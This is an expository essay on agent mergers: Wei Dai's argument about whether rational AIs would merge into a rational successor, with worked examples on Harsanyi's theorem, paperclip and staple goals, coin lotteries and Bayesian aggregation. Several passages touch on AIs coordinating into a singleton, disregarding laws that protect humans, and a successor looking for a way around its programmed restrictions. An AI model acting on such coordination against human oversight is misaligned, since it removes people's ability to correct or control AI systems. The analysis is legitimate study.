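# Agent merger: whether two rational agents will build a joint successor, and whether it will be rational

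## What a merger is and why agents might want one

An agent merger is a deal in which two agents with different goals or beliefs build a third agent, give it their resources and let it decide for both. Writers on advanced AI have discussed the idea since at least 2008, because AI systems might be able to design such an agent together and check its program before switching it on. Most of the theory behind it is older and comes from economics and moral philosophy.

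When two agents merge, they build a joint agent. We call the original agents the founders and the agent they build the successor. If the founders are rational, will they agree to merge, and will the successor be rational in the same sense? In 2008, the programmer and cryptographer Wei Dai argued that rational founders may refuse to merge into a rational successor and yet agree to merge into one that breaks the rules of rational choice.

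### Utility and the four axioms

Suppose Ann likes bananas most, coconuts least, and strawberries somewhere in between. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit examples like this one to show how probabilities can measure where strawberries fall between the other two. Ann can have either a strawberry for certain or a gamble that yields a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise. She takes the gamble when p is close to 1 and the strawberry when p is close to 0. At some value of p in between, she is indifferent, and that value is the utility of a strawberry to Ann, on a scale where a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Suppose the utility is 0.5 for a strawberry and, by the same test, 0.7 for an apple.

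A utility function assigns such a number to every outcome. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An even chance of a strawberry or an apple is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6 to Ann. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility is an expected utility maximiser. "Rational" has this meaning here unless otherwise noted.

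The scale is arbitrary. If we multiply all of Ann's numbers by 10 and add 3, the coconut gets 3, the strawberry 8, the apple 10 and the banana 13. The strawberry is still halfway between the coconut and the banana, and Ann makes the same choice between any two gambles as before. So her numbers cannot be compared with anyone else's as they stand. If Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.6 on his own scale, we cannot tell from the two figures whether he would enjoy it more than Ann would. This is harmless while each of them chooses alone, but it matters a good deal when somebody has to add their utilities together.

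Why should an agent's preferences fit on such a scale at all? In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that they do whenever they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.
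- Independence: a preference between A and B must not change when each is mixed with the same chance of a third outcome C.

Most of the argument about mergers depends on the independence axiom. Suppose Ann prefers an apple to a strawberry. She picks one of them and then flips a coin. She gets the fruit she picked if it lands tails and a coconut if it lands heads. Independence requires her to still pick the apple. The case for this is that her choice matters only if the coin lands tails, and in that case she is choosing between the same two fruits as before.

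The independence axiom implies that a gamble between two outcomes is never better than both of them. Suppose A is at least as good as B. If each is mixed with an even chance of A, the first mixture is just A and the second is a coin toss between A and B. By independence, A is at least as good as the coin toss. (In terms of utilities, the average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one.) An agent that is indifferent between A and B must therefore value the coin toss exactly as much as either, and one that would pay to have the coin tossed violates the axiom.

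An agent that satisfies the theorem's axioms behaves as if it had a utility function, though it need not have one written down inside it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives "coherence theorems" of this kind as one reason to expect agents to behave this way. The strength of that reason depends on how compelling the axioms are. They look compelling for Ann, who has only her own tastes to consult, but it is less obvious that they should bind an agent that acts for Ann and Bob together.

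So far everyone has known the odds. Usually an agent has to supply its own probabilities, and those it holds before making the relevant observations are its prior. Ann may think a closed box holds an apple with probability 0.9, while Bob thinks the probability is 0.2. They would then bid very different amounts for the box even if they had the same tastes in fruit. Neither need be irrational, since the four axioms constrain how an agent uses its probabilities but not which ones it starts with. Opening the box would settle the disagreement, but they may have to make their deal before they can open it.

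### What two agents can gain from a deal

Each of the two agents has its own expected utility. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives an example in which two companies send software agents to negotiate, and each company must choose a message format, either free language or a structured protocol. If both choose free language, the first company receives 5 and the second receives 3. If both choose the protocol, the first receives 3 and the second receives 5. If the formats differ, the agents cannot understand each other and both companies receive −2.

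A plan is Pareto-optimal when no other plan is better for one party without being worse for the other. It is Pareto-optimal for both companies to use free language, and also for both to use the protocol. Flipping a fair coin between these two plans, with both companies bound by the result, gives each an expected 4 and is also Pareto-optimal. By changing the coin's bias, the companies can reach every point on the straight line from (5, 3) to (3, 5), which is the Pareto frontier of the example. Any plan that leaves a chance of mismatched formats is not Pareto-optimal.

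Without a deal, each company might pick its format at random, leaning towards the one it likes. Madmon and Tennenholtz work out the stable version, in which the first company chooses free language with probability 7/12 and the second with probability 5/12. Mismatches are then common, and each company expects only 11/12. The disagreement point is what each party expects if no deal is made. Every point on the frontier is better for both companies than 11/12, so both have reason to make a deal. Their interests are opposed over which point to choose, and a party with a better disagreement point can hold out for more.

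### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose two founders build a rational successor. The standard answer to what its goal could be comes from the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 ethics paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, which considers how an impartial observer should rank outcomes for a whole society. Harsanyi made three assumptions. First, each individual maximises expected utility, and everybody uses the same probabilities. Second, the observer, or the group as a whole, also maximises expected utility. Third, a Pareto condition holds, meaning that if every individual is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

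These assumptions imply that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, which Mongin (1994) writes as u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b. Here uᵢ is the utility of individual i, aᵢ is that individual's weight, and b is a constant that doesn't affect any choice. For two founders, the successor's goal is therefore a₁u₁ + a₂u₂.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how assumptions that do not mention adding people's utilities can still lead to sums of them. In their derivation, Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Ann's utility for an apple is 0.7 and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.6. On the group's scale, a banana for each has utility 1 and a coconut for each has utility 0. The task is to find x, the group's utility when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

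We can start with the cases in which only one of them gets anything good. Let w be the group's utility when Ann has a banana and Bob a coconut. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of a banana and a 0.3 chance of a coconut. Bob has his coconut either way, so the group must be indifferent too. An apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob is therefore worth 0.7w to the group. Similarly, if v is the group's utility when Bob has the banana and Ann the coconut, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann is worth 0.6v.

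The next step is to compare two lotteries. In the first, a coin decides whether Ann and Bob both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In the second, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Both lotteries give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Ann and Bob are therefore each indifferent between the lotteries, so by the Pareto condition the group is too. The first lottery has an expected group utility of 0.5x, and the second has 0.5 × 0.7w + 0.5 × 0.6v. These must be equal, so x = 0.7w + 0.6v, which is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

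The derivation uses every assumption. Without shared probabilities, Ann might think the coin fair while Bob thought it loaded, and they would no longer both be indifferent between the lotteries. If the group were not an expected utility maximiser, it could prefer that Ann and Bob win or lose together, and the equation would not hold. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the derivation also relies on an assumption Harsanyi left unstated until 1992, that outcomes for different individuals can be freely recombined, so that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. Founders who compete for the same resources cannot rely on this, because they may be unable to both get their best outcomes. The 1955 theorem still holds without free recombination, but the proof needs harder algebra and the weights may no longer be unique.

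*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about an AI that acts on behalf of many people, carries the argument from ethics to AI by putting the AI in the observer's place, and it reaches the same weighted sum. In a merger the successor takes that place, and the Pareto condition has a practical justification. If the successor would choose a plan when another was better for both founders, they would do better to build a different successor. The assumption that the successor maximises expected utility doesn't have a similar justification. Two founders who care only about their own goals want the successor that serves those goals best, and have no reason to insist that it be rational unless rationality helps.

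Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights. In its original form it does not even guarantee that they are positive, because Harsanyi's condition covered only cases of indifference. A stronger Pareto condition, on which the group must also prefer whatever is better for one member and no worse for the rest, rules out zero and negative weights but still leaves their size open. This is partly because the utility scales are arbitrary, since multiplying all of Ann's utilities by 10 and dividing her weight by 10 changes nothing. But even with the scales fixed, a small change in the weights can switch the outcome from one member's favourite to another's. In the message format example, a successor that gave both companies a weight of 1 would find free language and the protocol equally good, with a total of 8 each. If the first company's weight were 1.1, free language would win by 8.5 to 8.3, and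 if it were 0.9, the protocol would win by 7.7 to 7.5.

Moral philosophers can appeal to impartiality to set the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add the principle that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being. If well-being can be compared between people, this principle puts everyone on the same scale. Founders have no duty to be impartial, so they have to bargain over the weights, and neither will accept weights that leave it worse off than it would be without an agreement.

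### "Trade or merge?"

*trade or merge?* (Dai 2008), a message sent on 16 July 2008 to SL4, a mailing list on superhuman AI and related subjects, made the case for merging. It began with two corporations that want to cooperate. They can trade, which involves the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and the opportunities they miss because each knows things the other does not. Or they can merge into one firm, which avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and employees pursue their own ends instead of the owners', plus the expense of watching them. A merged firm has to pay agency costs for as long as it exists.

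Dai observed that two AIs that want to cooperate face the same choice between trade and merger, but the balance of advantages may be different. They could create a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI would have no private goals to guard against, which would remove the main drawback of merger but leave those of trade unchanged. The original AIs would need to check only once, while building it, that it would pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running, a problem he had raised on the same list two days earlier, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

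If that is right for two AIs, it should be right for any number, since the merged agent can merge again with the next. Dai inferred, conditionally, that a society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals, whose goal would be a weighted average of the goals of all the original members. Merging ends repeated bargaining, but the founders still have to agree on the weights, and that one negotiation determines everything they will ever get. Private information also remains a problem, because a founder that can pass for stronger or more willing to fight than it is may obtain a larger weight. The founders would also need a way to check the successor, and Dai's message gives little detail on how they could do so.

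Dai considered two complications. The first is that some minds may be able to modify themselves but not to merge. A group of them could agree to each adopt the same combined utility function, and Dai expected this to work "just as well as merging" so long as someone, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement. Groups would then join into larger groups. Once only two groups were left, nobody outside them could act as the third party, so he doubted that self-modification would go all the way to a singleton. The second complication is that an intelligent mind may have goals that do not involve maximising anything, such as finding answers to philosophical questions. Dai replied that such a mind might satisfy those goals first and then treat the rest as an optimisation problem.

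He has held to the broad idea since. In his 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, he argued that AIs able to combine their utility functions would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans should not count on such laws to protect them. A companion post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, describes how to get much the same savings without a merger. Copies of a single AI, all loyal to the same person, could run a far larger part of the economy than a company does today, without needing explicit utility functions.

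### Merger, arbiter, self-modification and trade

Dai's message contrasts merger with trade and treats self-modification as a substitute for merger. These three are worth distinguishing from one another and from a fourth arrangement, which lies between merger and trade.

In a full merger, the founders transfer everything to the successor and stop acting independently. They then have nothing left with which to cheat, or to correct the successor if it turns out badly.

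An arbiter is a jointly built agent that settles its founders' disputes, whether or not they continue to exist beside it. The case where they do is more interesting. One reader's discussion of the scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes Consensus-1, a system that enforces a treaty and property rights with a robotic police force while two older AIs build their own chip factories. Madmon and Tennenholtz's mediators have milder powers. They can forbid certain moves, attach payments to others, or toss a coin and recommend a move to each side. A recommendation is enough in the message-format example, because a company that expects its partner to follow the coin would cause a mismatch by ignoring it, and would get −2.

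Surviving founders keep their own interests, though, so an arbiter that raises their total payoff may still leave one of them worse off. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two parties choose software for bargaining over a contract, and without a mediator each gets 3.90. If a mediator bans one of the tools, they get 4.62 and 3.85. The paper counts this as an improvement because the sum rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party loses 0.05 and would have refused if asked. A different pair of choices would give them 3.91 and 4.23, which is better for both than no mediation. But each party would gain by switching to something else, so the arbiter would need the power to enforce these choices, not just recommend them.

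Under mutual self-modification, the founders remain separate decision-makers with a common goal. They can do worse than a merged agent even when nobody cheats, so Dai's remark that this should work as well as merging is too optimistic. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) analyses two agents that share a utility function and each choose 0 or 1. The pair can settle at (1, 1) or (0, 0), while a single agent making both choices would always take (1, 1). For example, suppose the common utility is 2 when both choose 1, 1 when both choose 0, and 0 otherwise. An agent that expects its partner to choose 0 does best to choose 0 as well, although both would prefer (1, 1). A successor with a single decision procedure avoids this problem because it has no separate agents whose expectations must be coordinated.

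In trade, the founders keep their goals and resources and exchange goods or promises. Of the four arrangements, only trade needs neither a new agent nor a change of goals, but it is exposed to all the problems Dai listed. Still, trade can achieve nearly as much as a merger. Caspar Oesterheld studies cooperation between civilisations too far apart ever to meet. Each cooperates because doing so makes it more likely that others who reason the same way will cooperate too. He argues that they get the full gains from trade only if they all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. This is the goal Dai proposed for a successor, with the weights set by equal regard for all, but here the parties pursue it without building one. What the common goal should be is therefore partly a separate question from who carries it out.

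In July 2008 Dai assumed that the successor would maximise expected utility, using a linear combination of the founders' utility functions and a linear combination of their priors.

Less than two months later, on 7 September, Dai (2008) withdrew that assumption in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* because of two counterexamples, one about incompatible goals and one about conflicting beliefs. He argued that two rational AIs may be unwilling to merge into any rational successor but willing to merge into an irrational one, so we should not expect AIs to remain rational by the standard definition.

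## Paperclips and staples: two incompatible goals

In Dai's first counterexample, one AI's only goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and the other's is to turn it into staples. Each gets 1 util (a unit of utility) if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 utils otherwise. They cannot both succeed, since that would take 120% of the universe, but both could fail, for example if a war devastates them or if each converts exactly half.

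The example depends on the threshold. If each AI needed only 50%, they could split the universe and both get 1 util. As it is, an AI that gets 59% is no better off than one that gets nothing, so splitting the universe is pointless, but they can share the chance of success.

Each founder's utility is either 1 or 0, so its expected utility equals its probability of success. Dai gives no figures for these probabilities, so the ones here are made up for illustration. Suppose a successor with all the founders' resources would succeed with probability 0.90 if it pursued paperclips and 0.88 if it pursued staples. If the founders go to war instead, each has a 0.30 chance of reaching its goal, and there is a 0.40 chance that neither does.

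### Why one founder refuses

The successor Dai proposed in July 2008 maximises a weighted sum of the founders' utilities. Let w be the weight on paperclips and 1 − w the weight on staples. Going for paperclips then has an expected value of 0.90w to the successor, and going for staples has 0.88(1 − w). These are equal when w = 0.88/1.78, or about 0.494. The successor makes only paperclips if w is higher than this and only staples if it is lower.

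With equal weights, the joint successor pursues paperclips, which score 0.45 against 0.44 for staples. The paperclip founder gets a 0.90 chance of success and the staple founder gets none, because staples are slightly harder to make. The staple founder would do better in a war, so it refuses to merge. Lowering the weight on paperclips doesn't produce a compromise. The outcome stays the same until the weight falls below 0.494, when the successor switches to staples. The paperclip founder then has no chance of success, so it refuses.

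Tossing a fair coin between the two goals would be better than war for both:

| Plan | Paperclip founder's chance | Staple founder's chance |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Successor with a weight on paperclips above 0.494 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Successor with a weight on paperclips below 0.494 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Fair coin between paperclips and staples | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Dai's objection was that the successor would have to prefer the coin toss both to making paperclips for certain and to making staples for certain. The independence axiom rules out that preference, so a rational successor with equal weights would skip the toss and make paperclips.

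Dai's argument assumes that the founders know the two success probabilities before they merge. If they don't, a rational successor may be acceptable to both. Suppose that a survey of the available metals will show which item is easier to make, and that both founders think either result equally likely. The easier item will have a 0.90 chance of success and the harder one 0.88. A successor with equal weights would wait for the survey and then make the easier item. Before the survey, each founder expects 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45, which is better than war and slightly better than the 0.445 it would expect from a fair coin. The survey result replaces the coin flip, and the successor is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. This works only if both founders are sufficiently unsure which item will be easier. If both were 95% sure that it would be paperclips, the staple founder would expect only 0.05 ×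 0.90 = 0.045 from the same successor and would refuse.

### How large a chance each founder needs

According to Dai, the founder with the harder goal should agree only if the merger gives it "a close to 50% probability of success". Some readers objected that the threshold should depend on how the founder would fare in a war.

The numbers above support the objection. If the coin picks paperclips with probability q, the paperclip founder's chance of success is 0.90q, which is at least 0.30 when q is at least 0.333. The staple founder's chance is 0.88(1 − q), which is at least 0.30 when q is at most 0.659. Any q between these limits suits both founders, including one that leaves the staple founder with a chance of only 0.31.

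If the founders are not equally strong, the limits on the coin's odds change. Suppose war would give the paperclip founder a 0.60 chance of winning and the staple founder 0.10. The coin must then pick paperclips with a probability between 0.667 and 0.886. The staple founder would agree to a merger that gave it only slightly more than a 10% chance, because it has no better alternative.

Dai's figure makes more sense as a guess at the deal two equally strong founders would reach. The Nash bargaining solution, a well-known rule, picks the plan that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. If war would give each founder a 0.30 chance of success, the rule sets q at about 0.496, and their chances become 0.447 and 0.443. If war would give them chances of 0.60 and 0.10, their chances under the rule are about 0.70 and 0.20.

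Each founder would insist on nearly 50% only if the founders were evenly matched, war did almost no damage, and the successor were almost certain to succeed. For example, if war gave each founder 0.49 and the successor could not fail, both founders would accept a coin only if q were between 0.49 and 0.51, and they would gain very little by merging. If the successor's chances were 0.90 and 0.88 as before, no coin would suit both, since the paperclip founder would want q to be at least 0.544 and the staple founder would want it to be at most 0.443. This is because the successor's risk of failure would outweigh the damage avoided by not fighting.

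### Weighted sums and the shape of the frontier

Every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of the founders' utilities. This simple geometric result may seem to conflict with Dai's example, because the fair coin is Pareto-optimal and so must also maximise a weighted sum. Critch and Russell (2017) prove the result in *Servant of Many Masters* for an agent that follows a policy, meaning a complete plan for how to act on whatever it observes. They assume that the agent can mix policies, which means picking one at random at the start, with probabilities its designers choose, and following it to the end.

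For the proof, we draw each plan as a point. The horizontal coordinate is the paperclip founder's expected utility and the vertical coordinate is the staple founder's, so the all-paperclips plan is at (0.90, 0) and the all-staples plan is at (0, 0.88). A mixture of two plans lies on the straight line between their points, so the attainable points form a convex region, with no dents or holes.

The points that would be better for both founders than a given Pareto-optimal plan lie above it and to its right. They form a convex region, as the attainable points do, and none of them is attainable, so a straight line can be drawn between the two regions. The line passes through the plan's own point and does not slope upwards, so its equation is w₁x + w₂y = c, where neither weight is negative. Every attainable point lies on the line or on the side away from the better points. No plan therefore has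 a weighted sum above c, which is the Pareto-optimal plan's own sum.

The reverse is also true if both weights are positive. If a plan maximises the weighted sum, no other plan can be better for one founder and no worse for the other, because that other plan would have a higher weighted sum. The reverse can fail if one weight is zero, though Critch and Russell state it for that case too. A successor that gave staples no weight might not help the staple founder even when it could do so without making fewer paperclips.

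The proof would not work without lotteries between plans. Suppose the founders could also hold a peaceful race that gave each a 0.40 chance of success. Without lotteries, the race would be Pareto-optimal, because any plan that was better for one founder would leave the other with nothing. Yet no weights would select it, because its weighted sum is always 0.40, while the better of the two one-sided plans always has at least 0.445. With lotteries, the race is no longer Pareto-optimal, because tossing a fair coin between the one-sided plans gives the founders 0.45 and 0.44.

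In Dai's example, the frontier is the straight line from (0.90, 0) to (0, 0.88). Weights of about 0.494 on paperclips and 0.506 on staples match its slope, so they give every point on the frontier the same weighted sum, about 0.445. The fair coin maximises this sum, but so do all paperclips, all staples and every biased coin. The theorem therefore gives the founders weights for a plan they have already chosen, but on a flat frontier they cannot work out the plan from the weights.

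Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it on the forum LessWrong, argued that the founders would need a coin. Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a PhD student in computer science, asked in an online discussion why they would not just merge into the agent with these weights. That agent would be indifferent between the points on the line and might pick any of them, but each founder wants a particular point or one that is better for itself. A small change would also break the tie. If the chance of success with paperclips fell from 0.90 to 0.89, a successor with these weights would make only staples.

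Flat frontiers may be unusual. Slepnev expects the frontier to be curved for realistic agents, whose preferences are more complex than a wish for more of a single good, and there a fixed weighted sum is enough. Suppose each founder's utility is the square root of its share of the universe, so that the first part of the universe it gets is worth more to it than the last. The frontier is then a quarter of a circle. With equal weights, the successor splits the universe evenly and each founder gets √0.5, or about 0.71. If the weight on paperclips is 0.6, the paperclip founder's share is about 69%. A small change in the weights now makes a small change in the split, so the founders can bargain over the weights and get the compromise they want. A fair coin for the whole universe would give each only 0.5. (Founders who value every extra bit of the universe equally have a straight frontier again.)

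A frontier can also have a flat stretch that runs smoothly into a curve. The point where they meet is not a corner, so the only weights that select it also select the whole flat stretch. The founders can handle this with a tie-breaking rule, such as "among equally good plans, take the one that is best for paperclips". In Critch and Russell's model, which has finitely many actions and observations, the attainable region is a polygon, so this problem does not arise.

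### Flipping the coin first

The main reply to Dai's example is that the founders can toss the coin themselves. They hand over their power, toss a coin that both trust, and then build a successor that maximises the winner's utility function. This successor is rational, and nobody has to build an agent that likes coin tosses.

The founders can easily make a coin that they both trust. Each can seal a whole number from 0 to 99 before seeing the other's. They then open both, add them up and keep the last two digits. If they have agreed on a 50% chance for paperclips, paperclips win when the result is below 50. A founder that picks its own number at random knows that the other cannot bias the result.

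Slepnev set out a general version about ten years after Dai's message. He divides any conflict into bargaining, which decides which Pareto-optimal outcome the parties will aim for, and enforcement, which gets them there without cheating. He thinks bargaining is hard, mainly because nobody has found a good way to distinguish it from extortion. He considers enforcement fairly easy for AIs, and pictures it as a merger into a rational successor that maximises a weighted sum of the founders' utilities. In his view, the founders should bargain over a probability distribution over weights, rather than over the weights themselves, and then draw the weights from that distribution.

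In the paperclip case, the founders might agree to set the weight on paperclips at either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability. A weight of 0.4 leads to all staples and 0.6 to all paperclips, so the draw is equivalent to a fair coin flip. They could also draw the weight uniformly between 0 and 1. It would then exceed 0.494, and so lead to all paperclips, about 50.6% of the time. This gives the paperclip founder a 0.455 chance of success and the staple founder a 0.435 chance.

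Drawing the weights at random can be wasteful where the frontier is curved. In the square-root example, a coin flip between weights of 0.1 and 0.9 gives each founder about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.71 for a fixed weight of 0.5. The founders should therefore agree on a single pair of weights unless the point they want is on a flat stretch of the frontier. In that case, they should draw only between weights that lead to points on that stretch.

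In another discussion, Dai himself suggested a similar lottery for an AI meant to represent a group of people. The designers would build one AI for each member, with that member's utility function, and set a date on which one of the AIs, picked at random, may take over the universe. Until then the AIs can negotiate. The lottery then replaces war as the disagreement point. The paperclip and staple AIs could not improve on the lottery, because a coin toss between their goals is already on the frontier. Two AIs with square-root utilities would start from an expected utility of 0.5 each and could agree on an even split worth 0.71 to each.

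The same argument appears in the study of war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that, contrary to what had been thought, a peaceful settlement can suit two states even when they cannot divide a territory, because they can hold a lottery for it. Suppose the territory is worth 1, and war gives it to state A with probability p and to state B with probability 1 − p, but destroys a fraction d of its value. The states then expect p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d) from war. A lottery with the same odds would give them p and 1 − p in expectation, which is better for both whenever war does any damage. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.4, each side expects 0.30 from war, as in the paperclip example, and 0.50 from the lottery.

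Powell's result requires the two sides to agree on each side's chance of winning a war. If the paperclip and staple founders each believed they had a 0.60 chance of winning, no coin would satisfy both, because the paperclip founder would insist on at least a 0.667 probability of paperclips and the staple founder on at least a 0.682 probability of staples.

### Three ways to use a coin

Whether the successor is rational depends on when the coin is tossed. Dai's irrational successor violates the independence axiom because it strictly prefers the coin toss to either certain paperclips or certain staples.

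A successor can also be indifferent between paperclips and staples while its program makes it follow the coin. This violates no axiom, because a rational agent may settle a tie in any way. But the tie holds only when the weights are exactly right. If someone offered this successor a machine that would raise its chance of success with paperclips from 0.90 to 0.91, on the condition that it skip the toss, it would prefer to make paperclips. If its program still forced it to toss the coin, it would be a rational agent with limited options and would have a reason to look for a way around the restriction, whereas Dai's irrational successor could decline the offer without regret.

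If the founders toss the coin before they build anything, no successor has to choose between a coin toss and a certain outcome. Slepnev also described a version in which the new machine tosses the coin when it starts running and then becomes a maximiser of one goal or the other. The two versions are equivalent if the machine cannot make any choices before the toss. The founders are rational too. The paperclip founder would much rather have certain paperclips than a coin toss, and accepts the toss only because the staple founder would never agree to certain paperclips.

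The paperclip case supports a weaker conclusion than Dai drew from it. Rational founders may refuse every rational successor whose goal is known in advance, but they can agree to a lottery between rational successors. As a pair, however, the founders violate the independence axiom, because they choose the coin toss over either certain outcome. Harsanyi's theorem does not cover such a pair, since it assumes that the group maximises expected utility. Philosophers disagree about whether a group that prefers a fair lottery is making a mistake.

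### Why the loser may back out

Before the toss, the staple founder has a 0.44 chance of success if it takes part and 0.30 if it fights. Suppose the coin then picks paperclips. The staple founder's chance is now 0 if it keeps its word and still 0.30 if it fights, so an agent that cares only about staples has reason to fight. The paperclip founder can foresee this. If it expects a war whenever it wins and would start one whenever it loses, the coin toss changes nothing and both founders' chances return to 0.30.

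Both states would prefer the lottery to war, but they may be unable to commit themselves to the result. Powell sees this as the real obstacle to a peaceful settlement over something indivisible. He compares it to a contract dispute in which both parties would rather go to arbitration than pay for a lawsuit, if their chances of winning are similar either way. Arbitration helps them little if the loser can ignore the ruling or go to court anyway.

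AIs that can merge may be able to solve a problem that states can't: the loser of a coin toss can go back on the deal if it still controls its own factories and weapons. Before the toss, the founders can hand over everything to one machine, so that the loser has nothing left to fight with. They must then trust that machine to toss the coin fairly and obey the result, so they need a way to check its program before they give anything up.

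## The locked safe: two sets of beliefs

In Dai's second counterexample, the founders have different priors. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they can try to open it the next day, at a cost of $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils and the best other use of a dollar at 2 utils. Each has a guess it considers 90% likely to be right, but their guesses differ because their priors do. They must decide whether to merge before they can try the lock.

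If they stay apart, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils, more than the 2 utils it would get by keeping its dollar. If they merge into a successor with the average of their priors, the successor gives each guess a probability of 0.45. A try is worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 utils to it, so it tries neither guess. The founders foresee this and refuse to merge.

The figure of 0.45 implies that each founder gives the other's guess no chance. Even if each put its remaining 10% on the other's guess, the average would be only 0.5 and a try would be worth 1.5 utils, less than the dollar.

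### Who gets the contents

The result depends on who gets the contents of the safe, which Dai does not specify. Suppose the founder whose guess opens the safe keeps the contents, and each founder cares only about what it gets. A successor that leaves the safe shut gives each founder 2 utils, the value of its dollar. Each founder expects 2.7 utils on its own, so both refuse to merge.

A better way of combining the priors would not help. At most one guess is right, so the probabilities that any one agent gives to the two guesses add up to at most 1. The two tries together are worth at most 3 utils to a successor that adds up the founders' utilities, while leaving the safe alone is worth 4. Unequal weights don't change this, because a try is worth its dollar only if its chance of success is above 2/3, and no agent can consistently give both guesses more than 2/3. The successor could also try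 one guess first and keep the second dollar if the safe opens. With averaged priors and equal weights, that plan is worth 0.45 × 5 + 0.45 × 3 = 3.6 utils, still less than 4.

The answer changes if both founders can use the contents, for example if the safe holds a text they can copy. Opening it is then worth 6 utils to the successor. With averaged priors, trying both guesses is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the successor tries both. Each founder expects 2.7, as much as it expected on its own, so it has no reason to refuse.

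The outcome changes again if the founders share a goal and don't mind who holds what. Each then thinks the other is about to waste a dollar. By either founder's beliefs, the two separate tries bring 2.7 utils in total, against 4 if a successor leaves the safe alone, so both would welcome the merger. Dai presents the case as one about priors rather than utility functions, but it also requires the founders' utility functions to differ, since each must want the contents for itself.

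### Why a compromise fails

Both founders prefer two tries to none, but no rational successor that gives weight to both would make the two tries. Economists and statisticians had found the same conflict in groups of people. Harsanyi's theorem avoids it by assuming that everyone uses the same probabilities.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that maximise expected utility. They assumed that the group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its utilities only on the members' utilities. They also assumed that the group adopts any beliefs that all its members share and always makes Pareto-optimal choices. They proved that the rule for beliefs must then be dictatorial, meaning that the group always takes its probabilities from the same member.

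Ann and Bob's closed box can show what goes wrong with a compromise. Ann's probability that it holds an apple is 0.9, and Bob's is 0.2. Suppose they share a garden with room for one tree, and Ann wants a pear tree while Bob wants a plum tree. They could choose by opening the box, planting a pear tree if it holds an apple and a plum tree if it doesn't. Or they could hold a lottery with known odds, such as a 50% chance of each tree. Ann thinks the box gives her a 90% chance of a pear tree, and Bob thinks it gives him an 80% chance of a plum tree, so both prefer the box to any lottery in which the chance of a pear tree is between 20% and 90%.

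Suppose a group agent compromises on a probability of 0.55 for the apple. If it prefers pear trees, it will choose an 80% chance of a pear tree over the box. If it prefers plum trees, it will choose a 70% chance of a plum tree over the box, because it thinks the box offers only 45%. If it likes both trees equally, it is indifferent between the box and every lottery. In each case it departs from a preference Ann and Bob share. Any other probability between 0.2 and 0.9 has the same defect. To respect all their shared preferences, the agent must either want a pear tree and be at least as confident of the apple as Ann, or want a plum tree and be at least as doubtful as Bob. Hylland and Zeckhauser's rule for beliefs has to work whatever the members' tastes are, so it cannot use a compromise probability even when their tastes are harmless.

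In 1989, Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish dropped the requirement that the group combine beliefs and utilities separately. They took two expected utility maximisers who differ in both, and asked which rational agents would respect every strict preference that the two share. They found that the only such agents are copies of the original two, and called these compromises autocratic.

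The garden example contains most of the argument. Suppose the group agent sides with Ann about the trees, and so gives the apple a probability of at least 0.9. For lotteries with known odds, Harsanyi's theorem applies, so the agent's utility is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's. If Bob's weight were positive, there would be two outcomes where Ann slightly prefers one, Bob strongly prefers the other, and the agent sides with Bob. The reasoning used for the trees would then require the agent to give the apple a probability of at most 0.2. It cannot do both, so Bob's weight is zero. The agent's probability for the apple also cannot exceed Ann's. If there is a prize that both want, they would both rather have a 95% chance of it than bet on the apple, and the agent has to agree.

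*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) extends the result to groups of any size, using Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences. The result assumes that the members are sufficiently varied. In the simplest version, no member's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' (plus a constant), and the same goes for their probabilities. If the group must respect strict preferences that all members share, it has to copy one member. If it must also side with any member who has a preference while the rest are indifferent, no solution exists. A copy of Ann fails this stronger test when only Bob has a preference, because the copy is indifferent whenever Ann is.

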